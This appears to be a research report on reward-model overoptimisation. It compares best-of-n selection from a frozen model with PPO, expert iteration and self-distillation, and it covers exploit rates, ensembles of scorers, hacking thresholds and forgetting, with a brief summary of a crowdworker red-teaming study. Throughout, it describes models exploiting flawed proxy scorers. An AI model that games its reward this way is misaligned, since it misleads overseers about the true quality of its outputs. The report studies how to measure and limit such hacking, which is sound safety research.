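Variety is hard to measure well. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token-level entropy does not capture two important aspects of it, which are how many new problems extra attempts solve and how many distinct strategies the attempts use. In their test, a model had to find paths through a graph whose routes ran through different categories, such as birds or fruits. They sampled 64 attempts and counted the categories. An experimenter with coding tasks could count distinct algorithms in the same way.

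In the inspection test, readers for A and B should see the winners. D and E never have one fixed training set, so their readers should see 200 attempts drawn at random, across the whole run, from those that training made more likely. Another group of readers should make forecasts from base-model attempts alone. If their forecasts are just as accurate, reading the selected attempts didn't improve the forecasts.

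In E, the developer can also apply a veto in two ways, either by dropping the attempt from the batch or by keeping it and scoring it as a failure, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. Dropping the attempt is closer to the veto in B, but a developer would probably score it as a failure, so the experiment should include both.

Each trained arm needs several random seeds, because the comparison is between training runs, not individual attempts. Suppose the exploit rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With three seeds per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two arms is about 3.4 points either way. With ten seeds, it is about 1.4 points. Three seeds, the number Nicolicioiu and colleagues used for their graph task, could be enough to detect a large effect but hardly enough to show that A and B are equal. Arms A and F have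 no training seeds. If the scorer is a learned reward model, the experimenter should train several and repeat every arm, including A and F, with each one, because an exploit may depend on the quirks of one scorer.

The registration should also state the target reward, the margin within which results count as equal, and the rule for choosing checkpoints. With five measurements, seven arms and several levels of reward, an experimenter who chose the comparisons afterwards could almost certainly find support for either explanation.

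### The nearest published experiments

| Study | Arms covered | Outcome apart from task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | A and E | Success of human attackers |
| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* | A and F | Constraint violations by robots |
| Khalaf and colleagues | A and F | Gold reward |
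| Shenfeld and colleagues | D, E and G, with supervised training on outside data | Forgetting |
| *Retaining by Doing* | Close relatives of B, C and G, with E | Forgetting |

Shenfeld and colleagues come closest to the factorial design. They compared four kinds of training on science questions, varying whether the training used fresh attempts from the model and whether it included wrong answers. But their offline examples came from outside sources and were not selected from the base model's own attempts, so the offline arms cannot substitute for B.

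Ganguli and colleagues measured safety most directly. They recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make dialogue models behave badly, and randomly assigned them to models without telling them which one. In the frozen arm, the system drew sixteen responses and showed the attacker the two that a preference model rated least harmful. In the trained arm, reinforcement learning maximised the same preference model's score. The frozen system was the hardest to attack at all three model sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Larger trained models were harder to attack than smaller ones.

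The reason for this apparent advantage of frozen selection remains open. The study did not match the two arms on reward, so the frozen arm may have applied more pressure towards harmlessness. Its scorer also checked every reply during the attacks, while the trained model had no scorer. The frozen arm tended to be harmless by being evasive, which would lower its score on a gold measure that included helpfulness. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so a repeat would have to treat attacks by the same person as related. Testing a distilled copy of the best-of-sixteen system against the same attackers would have shown whether the resistance survived when the selection was trained into the weights.

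## At equal measured reward, does selection exploit the scorer less than gradient training?

The evidence so far gives no good reason to expect selection from a frozen model to exploit the scorer less than policy-gradient training does at the same proxy reward. In the main study that measured both, the two methods lost gold reward in much the same way. Selection at first gained slightly more gold reward for the same proxy reward, but training reached a higher peak. Later work has mostly examined one method at a time. It shows that selection can exploit a flawed scorer badly, and that several changes to the selection rule limit the damage without changing the weights.

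### The founding comparison

Gao and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 with GPT-3-era models and the synthetic gold reward described earlier. Their 1.2-billion-parameter policy had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. They drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt for best-of-n and used PPO for reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in the main runs. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, then tracked gold reward as optimisation grew stronger.

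One of their prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned these answers.

| n | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels, or possibly clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
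| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer had appeared by the tenth draw, but the proxy scored the answer "tornado" much higher. The gold model has faults too, since it scored "pothole" above "sponge".

Averages over many prompts are far smoother than this. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change, so $d$ behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with

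$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where each method has its own α and β, and these also depend on the proxy. A larger α makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to zero, where its slope would be infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

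The peaks follow by differentiation. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so gold reward is highest at

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

The gold score for best-of-n peaks at a distance of α/2β, which one caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score itself. Best-of-n loses all of its gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses all of its gain at *e* times its own peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so their peaks came later and were higher.

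For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 attempts per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion attempts. Selection from a frozen model is often mild in practice simply because strong selection requires so many attempts. Repeated distillation weakens this limit, because each round multiplies the effective n while adding only a few samples.

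### Why equal KL divergence misleads

Best-of-n reaches 10 nats at n = 60,000, but PPO may have hardly begun optimising at that point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that, in PPO runs with much smaller models, gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. A comparison at 10 nats might therefore make gradient training look safer when it has only optimised less.

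Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike at equal proxy reward, but two differences remained. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed a bigger rise in proxy reward to deliver the same gold reward as best-of-n. It then reached a higher peak in gold reward. On these results, selection is the better choice for a modest improvement, and PPO is better for the largest possible improvement, provided that somebody measures gold reward and stops training in time.

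The missing KL penalty probably helped PPO in the early part of this comparison. In separate runs, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but left gold reward unchanged. Before gold reward peaks, a penalised run would therefore have less of it than an unpenalised run at the same proxy reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Some recent model developers also omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

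A 6-billion-parameter policy started with higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues do not think this trend must continue. Their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and they think the fitted curves may fail for models that can.

### Where a difference could come from

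A short derivation shows how much room there is for the two methods to differ. For one prompt, let $g(s)$ be the average gold reward among the base model's attempts with proxy score $s$. Best-of-n favours attempts only by their scores, so at any given score it keeps the base model's mixture of good and bad attempts. Its expected gold reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}[\text{gold}(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_n}[g(s)].$$

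The same $g$ applies to soft best-of-n, the ideal solution of KL-penalised training and a perfectly distilled copy. If two of these have the same distribution of scores, they have the same gold reward, but if only their average scores match, their gold rewards can differ. For example, when $g$ rises and then falls, a method with more widely spread scores may produce more attempts that score past the peak.

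Gradient training can also change the mixture at each score. In the toy task with a pass/fail scorer, it made exploits rarer or more common among the passing attempts, depending on which kind of success the base model produced more often. The mathematics doesn't determine which method exploits the scorer more at equal measured reward. The similar curves in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggest that PPO did not, on average, change the mixture much in that setting.

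The type of error in the scorer also matters. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any gain in proxy reward is noise, but gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues call this regressional overoptimisation, following Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of how measures fail once they become targets. This kind of error alone cannot explain why gold reward eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to attempts unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

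Best-of-n can exploit a chance error in the score of a single answer. Training changes weights that are shared across all prompts, so it should mainly exploit errors that follow a pattern. This might explain why PPO reached the higher gold peak, but not why it had the larger gap at first.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of policy gradients, describes a possible reason for the early gap. Suppose a bad output has a proxy score above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. Maximising the proxy would eventually move the policy past the bad output, so this is not reward hacking in the usual sense. But the policy can stall near that output on the way, having raised its proxy reward with little gain in gold reward. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it rejects the bad output whenever the sample contains a higher-scoring one. Nobody has shown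 that such stalling happened in Gao and colleagues' runs.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in policy-gradient training. For example, if a scorer ranked every answer correctly but gave them all nearly the same score, best-of-n would work perfectly, while plain policy-gradient training would barely change the model. An experiment with one scorer can therefore favour one of the methods because of how the scores are spaced, even if neither method exploits the scorer.

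### Ensembles under both methods

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the comparison of best-of-n and PPO with open models and tested whether several proxies would be harder to exploit than one. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The researchers trained five proxies on the same preference data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

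Suppose five proxies give an exploit scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give an honest answer 2.5. Selecting on the mean picks the exploit, which averages 3. Selecting on the lowest score picks the honest answer, because the exploit's lowest score is 2. Selecting on the mean minus half the variance also picks the honest answer, because the exploit then gets only 1. These two cautious rules work here because only one proxy scores the exploit too high. They would not catch an error that all five had learned from the same data.

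Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule. All three rules raised final gold reward above that of an average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean training labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But with those partly wrong labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy and wrong labels, the penalty had to be twenty times as strong, which reduced performance considerably.

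This does not establish that selection is easier to guard, because Coste and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence and did not match the methods on proxy reward. PPO may have needed more protection because it optimized the proxies harder. The researchers also had little room to extend the best-of-n runs, since generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

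### How badly can frozen selection go wrong?

Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied selection alone and proved that expected gold reward changes direction at most once as best-of-n or best-of-Poisson selection gets stronger. If the reward rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

The toy task has such a threshold when the scorer ranks exploits above honest successes. Best-of-n returns an honest success with probability $0.95^n-0.7^n$, which peaks at 61.7% when n = 6. An operator who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement well beyond n = 6.

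To find the threshold for continuous scores, let $r(u)$ be the average gold reward at quantile $u$ of the proxy. The threshold satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\log u$ is negative below the quantile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. At n = 8, a slight increase in n moves probability from attempts below roughly the 88th percentile to attempts above it. The threshold is the value of n at which this shift stops increasing gold reward. The HedgeTune algorithm solves the equation, but it needs a sample of attempts with gold scores, so an operator has to obtain reliable judgements at least once.

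Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy they had made deliberately misleading among the top scores. When only the top 5% of scores contained errors, well-tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. They then used proxies with 44 million parameters to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward rose and then fell, tuning recovered its peak. When a proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best setting was no selection.

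Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also studied selection alone, in a theoretical paper with no trained policy for comparison. They measured gold performance by win rate against the base model, counting ties as half. They measured the scorer's error, ε, by how often it disagrees with the gold measure about which of two base attempts is better. Up to a constant factor, the gold win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

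$$N\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\|\pi_0),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The part with ε measures exploitation. It grows with N because best-of-N can make any attempt up to N times as likely, including one that the scorer misjudges. The other part is the average, over base attempts, of the amount by which $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ exceeds M. It measures good outputs that are too rare for N draws to find, and it shrinks as N grows. Sriraman and Block prove that with a well-chosen N, no other way of choosing from base samples has a much better worst case.

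The toy task shows how loose the exploitation bound can be. With exploits ranked first, ε is 0.06, counting a pair tied under only one of the two measures as half a disagreement. At N = 8, the win rate is 85% under the scorer and 68% under the gold measure. This 17-point gap is well inside the 48 points that the basic limit of Nε allows. At N = 64, the scorer's win rate is 97%, but the true rate is 39%, worse than the base model. Nε is then 3.8, which places no limit on the gap because win rates cannot differ by more than 1. Learned scorers can have much larger errors. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the proxies agreed with held-out labels on only 60% to 75% of pairs, though some of those labels may have been deliberately wrong.

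Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N attempts and return one of the top N/M at random. The limit on how much likelier an attempt can become then depends on M, so drawing more attempts no longer strengthens the selection. In the toy task with M = 8, this method returns an exploit about 40% of the time, whether it chooses from the best eight of 64 attempts or the best 80 of 640. Plain best-of-64 returns one 96% of the time. But 40% is still high, and choosing a better M requires knowing how bad the scorer is.

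In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) offer a more practical remedy, which is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. When the network predicts an answer's features badly, the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score, because the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. In one example, a long and wrong answer to a problem about laundry ranked first of 1,000 on the reward model's score and 996th after the penalty.

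The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three sets of reasoning problems, with N up to 512. The gold measure was whether the answer was correct, which is more reliable than another reward model's score. The table shows accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Problems | Scorer alone | Scorer with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
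| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

At N = 512 on GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the penalised method at its best N with the plain method at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, plain selection ended with almost no correct answers, and the most accurate method did not use the scorer. Although the small network had seen only GSM8K prompts in training, the penalty carried over to other problems reasonably well.

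These failures occurred with the weights unchanged, so freezing the weights gives little protection when a poor scorer is used to select from hundreds of attempts. Because Yu and colleagues trained no policy, their results do not show whether PPO with the same reward model would have ended higher or lower.

A comparison at equal proxy reward is also meaningful only if both arms use the same scorer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ran best-of-N on Gemma models with three reward models, using 1,000 prompts and N up to 405. Of the three sets of winners, those chosen by the standard reward model had the highest normalised proxy scores from the model that chose them, but the lowest scores from a separate gold model.

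### Repeated rounds with a new scorer

An operator can replace the scorer instead of changing how strongly to follow it. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge new attempts from the latest policy, a developer trains a new reward model on their judgements, and training continues against that model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Split a total distance $d$ into k equal rounds, and assume that distances add up and that every new reward model has the same α and β. Each round then contributes

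$$\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right),$$

and the k rounds together give $d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$. The gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$, which grows more slowly with each added round. Expert iteration with a fixed scorer gets none of this gain, because fresh attempts alone do not correct the scorer's errors.

Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds, using PPO with a small KL penalty in each. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 and 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model provided judgements in place of human judges. The proxies became more accurate from round to round, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

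Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last policy, an early exploit could do lasting harm. In one such set of runs, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though the proxies had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's outputs becoming less varied.

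This experiment studied only training, but the failed recovery resembles what happened in the toy task, where the twice-distilled model rarely made the attempts that a better scorer would choose. Restarting from the original weights avoids much of this problem, and selection from a frozen model never has it.

### The missing curves

A brief search found no experiment that plots proxy and gold reward for distilled best-of-n or expert iteration alongside frozen best-of-n and PPO, though one may exist. Amini and colleagues came fairly close in a test on Reddit summaries, where they used a separate reward model to judge the results, but they did not match the methods on proxy reward.

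*HexIt* (2026) compared expert iteration with policy-gradient methods on a task outside language, dividing solid shapes into six-sided blocks, and gave them the same number of attempts and training steps. The policy-gradient methods each ran three rounds of 1,024 attempts, and all of them ended worse than they began. PPO and GRPO collapsed unless a guard stopped the updates when the policy moved too far. With the guard, which stopped training after 20 of the 1,000 steps in each round, the policies still lost between a third and more than half of their wins. These results show a failure of optimisation, but they don't show which method exploits its scorer more, because the methods were not compared at equal reward and there was no separate gold measure.

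The missing curves would be fairly easy to produce. Coste and colleagues' collection, which Khalaf and colleagues reused, contains 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, each with a gold score. An experimenter could score the answers with one proxy, train a model on the best-of-n winners for some of the prompts, and compare it with frozen best-of-n and PPO on the rest. If the trained model fell below the curve for frozen best-of-n, the loss would have come from training the selection into the weights, since both systems would have used the same scorer and winners.

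## Which methods change abilities they were not asked to change?

Selecting among a frozen model's attempts leaves its other abilities unchanged, but training on the selected attempts can change them because every task uses the same weights. The damage depends mainly on where the training attempts come from. In experiments so far, models lost considerable ability on other tasks after supervised training on another model's answers or their own old ones, and much less after training on fresh attempts.

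Researchers call such losses forgetting and usually measure them as a fall in benchmark scores. Benchmarks capture only part of off-target change, which is only one of the five parts of controllability. A model can keep all its scores and still learn an exploit or become harder to correct.

### Four sources of training answers

*Retaining by Doing* comes closest to comparing the methods in this report. The researchers trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one target task at a time: following precise instructions (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU), or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They measured the gain in accuracy on that task and the drop, which is the average decline on tasks outside training. Those tasks included the other two targets, a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests.

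Three of the methods were supervised. The first trained on correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The second, Self-SFT, drew five answers per prompt from the original model and kept all the correct ones, so it is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The third, Iterative-SFT, drew new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), which makes it a form of expert iteration. The fourth method, GRPO, drew new answers for every update. The researchers also ran plain REINFORCE as a check.

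The table gives the gain and then the drop, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and target task | Larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
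| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Llama 8B gained 25.5 points on Countdown when trained on the larger model's answers, but lost 36.4 points elsewhere. With GRPO it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing elsewhere. In the last row, which comes closest to a comparison at matched reward, REINFORCE and supervised training gained about the same on the puzzle, but only supervised training lost points elsewhere (29.2).

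Some of this loss may come from a change in how the model formats its answers. The researchers also tested the models on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests with those of GPT-4. Llama 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training and none after supervised training on Countdown. A model that answered every request as if it were a number puzzle would get such a score even if it had kept its knowledge. *Retaining by Doing* cites earlier work in which a little retraining, or a well-chosen prompt, restored forgotten abilities. This kind of damage may therefore be easier to undo than the benchmark drop suggests.

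Self-SFT matters more here because its data come from the model itself and passed the same scorer. The next table shows the drops for the two smaller models.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
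| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

In three of the six cases, training on the model's own correct answers damaged its other abilities slightly more than training on answers from another source. Selecting whole attempts therefore does not by itself protect those abilities once a developer trains on the selected attempts. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but the model then fell short of GRPO's accuracy on the target task, even after ten epochs instead of two.

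Refreshing the answers greatly reduced forgetting. The researchers ran Iterative-SFT on both Qwen models, on instruction and knowledge tasks, until it matched the accuracy of supervised training on the larger model's answers. At that point it showed little or no forgetting. It still selected successful answers and trained on them with ordinary supervised learning, and those answers could be up to one epoch old.

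### Why old answers do more damage

During the first epoch, Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT both train on correct answers from the original model. They differ only from the second epoch on, when Self-SFT reuses those answers and Iterative-SFT trains on new ones. Unless the runs differed in some other setting, such as the learning-rate schedule, Self-SFT's extra damage comes from continuing to train on the original model's answers after the model has changed.

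The gradient suggests why. Let $q$ be the distribution of the kept answers, $\pi$ the current model, $p$ its pass rate and $\pi_S$ the distribution of its current successes. The supervised update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\nabla\log\pi]=\underbrace{\frac{\nabla p}{p}}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\nabla\log\pi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[\nabla\log\pi]}_{\text{pull towards the kept answers}}.$$

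The selection part makes the model pass more often, and it shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%. The other part trains the model to reproduce the answers in the kept set. With fresh answers, $q$ equals $\pi_S$ and this part averages out to zero. With old answers, it persists until the model's successes have the same distribution as the kept ones. Five answers per prompt are a tiny sample of the ways to write a correct solution, so the model has to learn their exact wording. This requires changes to shared weights that the task does not need and that can disturb other abilities. The derivation explains the direction of the result but not its size.

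*Retaining by Doing* offers a different explanation, based on a simulation in which outputs lie on a line and their probabilities form two bell curves. The larger curve, with 75% of the probability, represents old knowledge, and the smaller one represents the new task. The model starts with its old curve roughly in place and its new curve too far to the left. Supervised learning trains on samples from the new curve's correct position. It first stretches the model's new curve to cover them and then takes probability from the old one. By the time the model has learned the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge has fallen by 0.12. Reinforcement learning trains on samples from the model itself and shifts the new curve into place, leaving the old one almost unchanged.

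The result depends on the starting point. If the model starts with only one hump, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised learning, with losses of 0.70 and 0.64. With two humps, reinforcement learning also begins to cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does. The simulation suggests that training on fresh attempts protects a model from forgetting if it can already do something close to the task, as most fine-tuned language models can. The simulation fits training on a larger model's answers better than Self-SFT, whose answers come from the model's own starting distribution.

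### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept their old abilities far better than models given supervised training on answers from an outside source. The trade-off under supervised training was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses in other abilities. For science questions, the trade-off was no better at 14 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

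Language models are expensive to train hundreds of times, so the researchers built a toy task. They first trained a small network to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even digit, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation between runs in how much of its ability to recognise clothing the network lost (R-squared of 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved were much worse predictors, with R-squared values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R-squared for KL divergence was 0.71.

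This rule would be useful to an operator because it requires no list of the abilities that might suffer. To test it directly, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out, for each picture, the always-correct labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the original network, then trained a copy of the network on labels drawn from it. Suppose the network gives a picture of a four a 30% chance of being "4", 20% of being "8", 10% of being another even digit and 40% of being odd. This labelling drops the odd digits and keeps the other proportions, so it uses "4" half the time and "8" a third of the time. Supervised training on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did.

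The researchers call this distribution an oracle. It is what rejection sampling produces by drawing from the original model and keeping whatever passes. Fitting this distribution closely was the best method in the toy task, but Self-SFT, which aims at the same kind of target in language models, was among the worst. This is probably because a network choosing among ten labels can match the target closely, whereas a language model is trained on only five of a vast number of possible answers.

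The divergences in *Retaining by Doing* support this explanation. If training only shifted probability from failures to successes, without changing the proportions within each group, raising the pass rate to 99% would move the model by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, in the KL direction that both papers use. On Countdown, the two small models moved by 797 and 896 under Self-SFT. Even if these figures are totals over the 100 test examples, they come to 8 or 9 nats per example, so most of the movement did nothing to raise the pass rate.

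*Retaining by Doing* nevertheless disputes the rule, because the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across its two small models, three tasks and three methods. That calculation pools tasks whose divergences differ widely in scale, from below 50 on knowledge questions to the hundreds on Countdown. Within each task, the same published figures give correlations of 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and Countdown, each from only six points. Most of that agreement comes from GRPO, which had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting. Between Self-SFT and training on the larger model's answers, the method with the larger divergence forgot less in four of six cases. An operator could reasonably use KL divergence on the new task as a warning sign, but these results don't support using it to rank two supervised methods.

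Besides benchmark scores, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using trained models with about the same accuracy on the new task. On a scale where 1 means the same local structure as the original, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one scored 0.56, so supervised training had changed more than the format of the answers.

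### Fresh attempts or failed attempts?

Unlike supervised training, GRPO uses fresh attempts from the model and learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts from the model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
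| Fixed answers from outside | Supervised training: much forgetting | SimPO, a preference method: much forgetting |

The results differ between the rows but hardly between the columns, so the difference came from using fresh attempts rather than from including failures. However, the fixed answers also came from outside the model, so this test doesn't separate the effect of their age from that of their origin. Self-SFT helps separate the two, because the model trained on its own old answers and still forgot heavily.

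Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached the same broad finding in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, but explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence. After supervised training on all seven, its accuracy on the first task, a set of school science questions, fell from 95.2% to 76.1%. Its score on MMMU, a general test with images, started at 52.1% and fell to 40.1% after supervised training, but rose to 54.2% after reinforcement learning. The supervised runs used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs, which could account for part of the gap.

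Papers describe Lai and colleagues' explanation differently. *Retaining by Doing* describes it as an implicit restraint that comes from a particular advantage estimator, the formula that turns an attempt's score into a positive or negative weight. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as learning from negative examples. In a revision dated June 2026, Lai and colleagues themselves credit selective updates, meaning that reinforcement learning changes the model mostly on problems where it can already produce a sensible answer, while supervised training also forces it to imitate answers to problems beyond its ability.

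Self-SFT is also a problem for this last version, because it trains only on prompts that the original model solved at least once in five attempts. That makes it selective in much the same way, yet it still forgets. The evidence against the advantage estimator is more mixed. On knowledge questions, REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimator, forgot almost nothing in Qwen 7B and gained nearly as much as GRPO. On Countdown it gained far less than GRPO, so its low forgetting there is weak evidence about the estimator. In Llama 8B trained on instructions, the two methods gained about the same, but REINFORCE lost 7.7 points and GRPO lost 3.4, so the estimator may have helped there. A KL penalty is a weaker candidate. Removing it from GRPO made little difference in *Retaining by Doing*, except in Llama models trained on instructions, and Lai and colleagues also conclude that it is not the main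 cause.

### Copying a reinforcement-learned model

If fresh attempts protect a model, the protection could come from the training process or from the distribution that training reaches. The copy that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on a reinforcement-learned model's outputs forgot no more than that model did, which suggests that the distribution matters. These outputs were fixed data from another model, like the data that did so much damage elsewhere, but they did no extra damage here because they came from a distribution close to the base model's.

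A supervised method forgot little when its data were close to the base model's distribution and a great deal when they were not, which weakens any attempt to attribute forgetting to selection or policy gradients themselves. If arm B in the proposed experiment forgot more than arm E, the most likely reason would be that E had settled on a distribution closer to the base model. In that case, the arm trained on E's outputs should forget as little as E. A developer could also limit forgetting in several copies of the same base model by running reinforcement learning on one and training the others on its outputs.

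This test accompanied the toy task, where a copy can be nearly perfect. *Retaining by Doing* also trained language models on attempts from a GRPO run. These models gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more, but still did much better than Self-SFT. A copy of a language model therefore seems to keep most of the protection against forgetting.

### Loss of variety on the trained task

A model can keep its other abilities and still lose alternative ways of solving the task it was trained on. Training on fresh attempts does not prevent this loss, which Zhu and colleagues observed when they trained only on successful attempts.

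Nicolicioiu and colleagues found a stronger version of the problem in self-distillation. In their method, the model makes several attempts, and the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, is given a correct one. The student then learns to match, token by token, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the student's own attempts, which are always newly generated. Unlike in best-of-n distillation, the student never imitates the winning text directly, though it still learns from attempts that passed the scorer.

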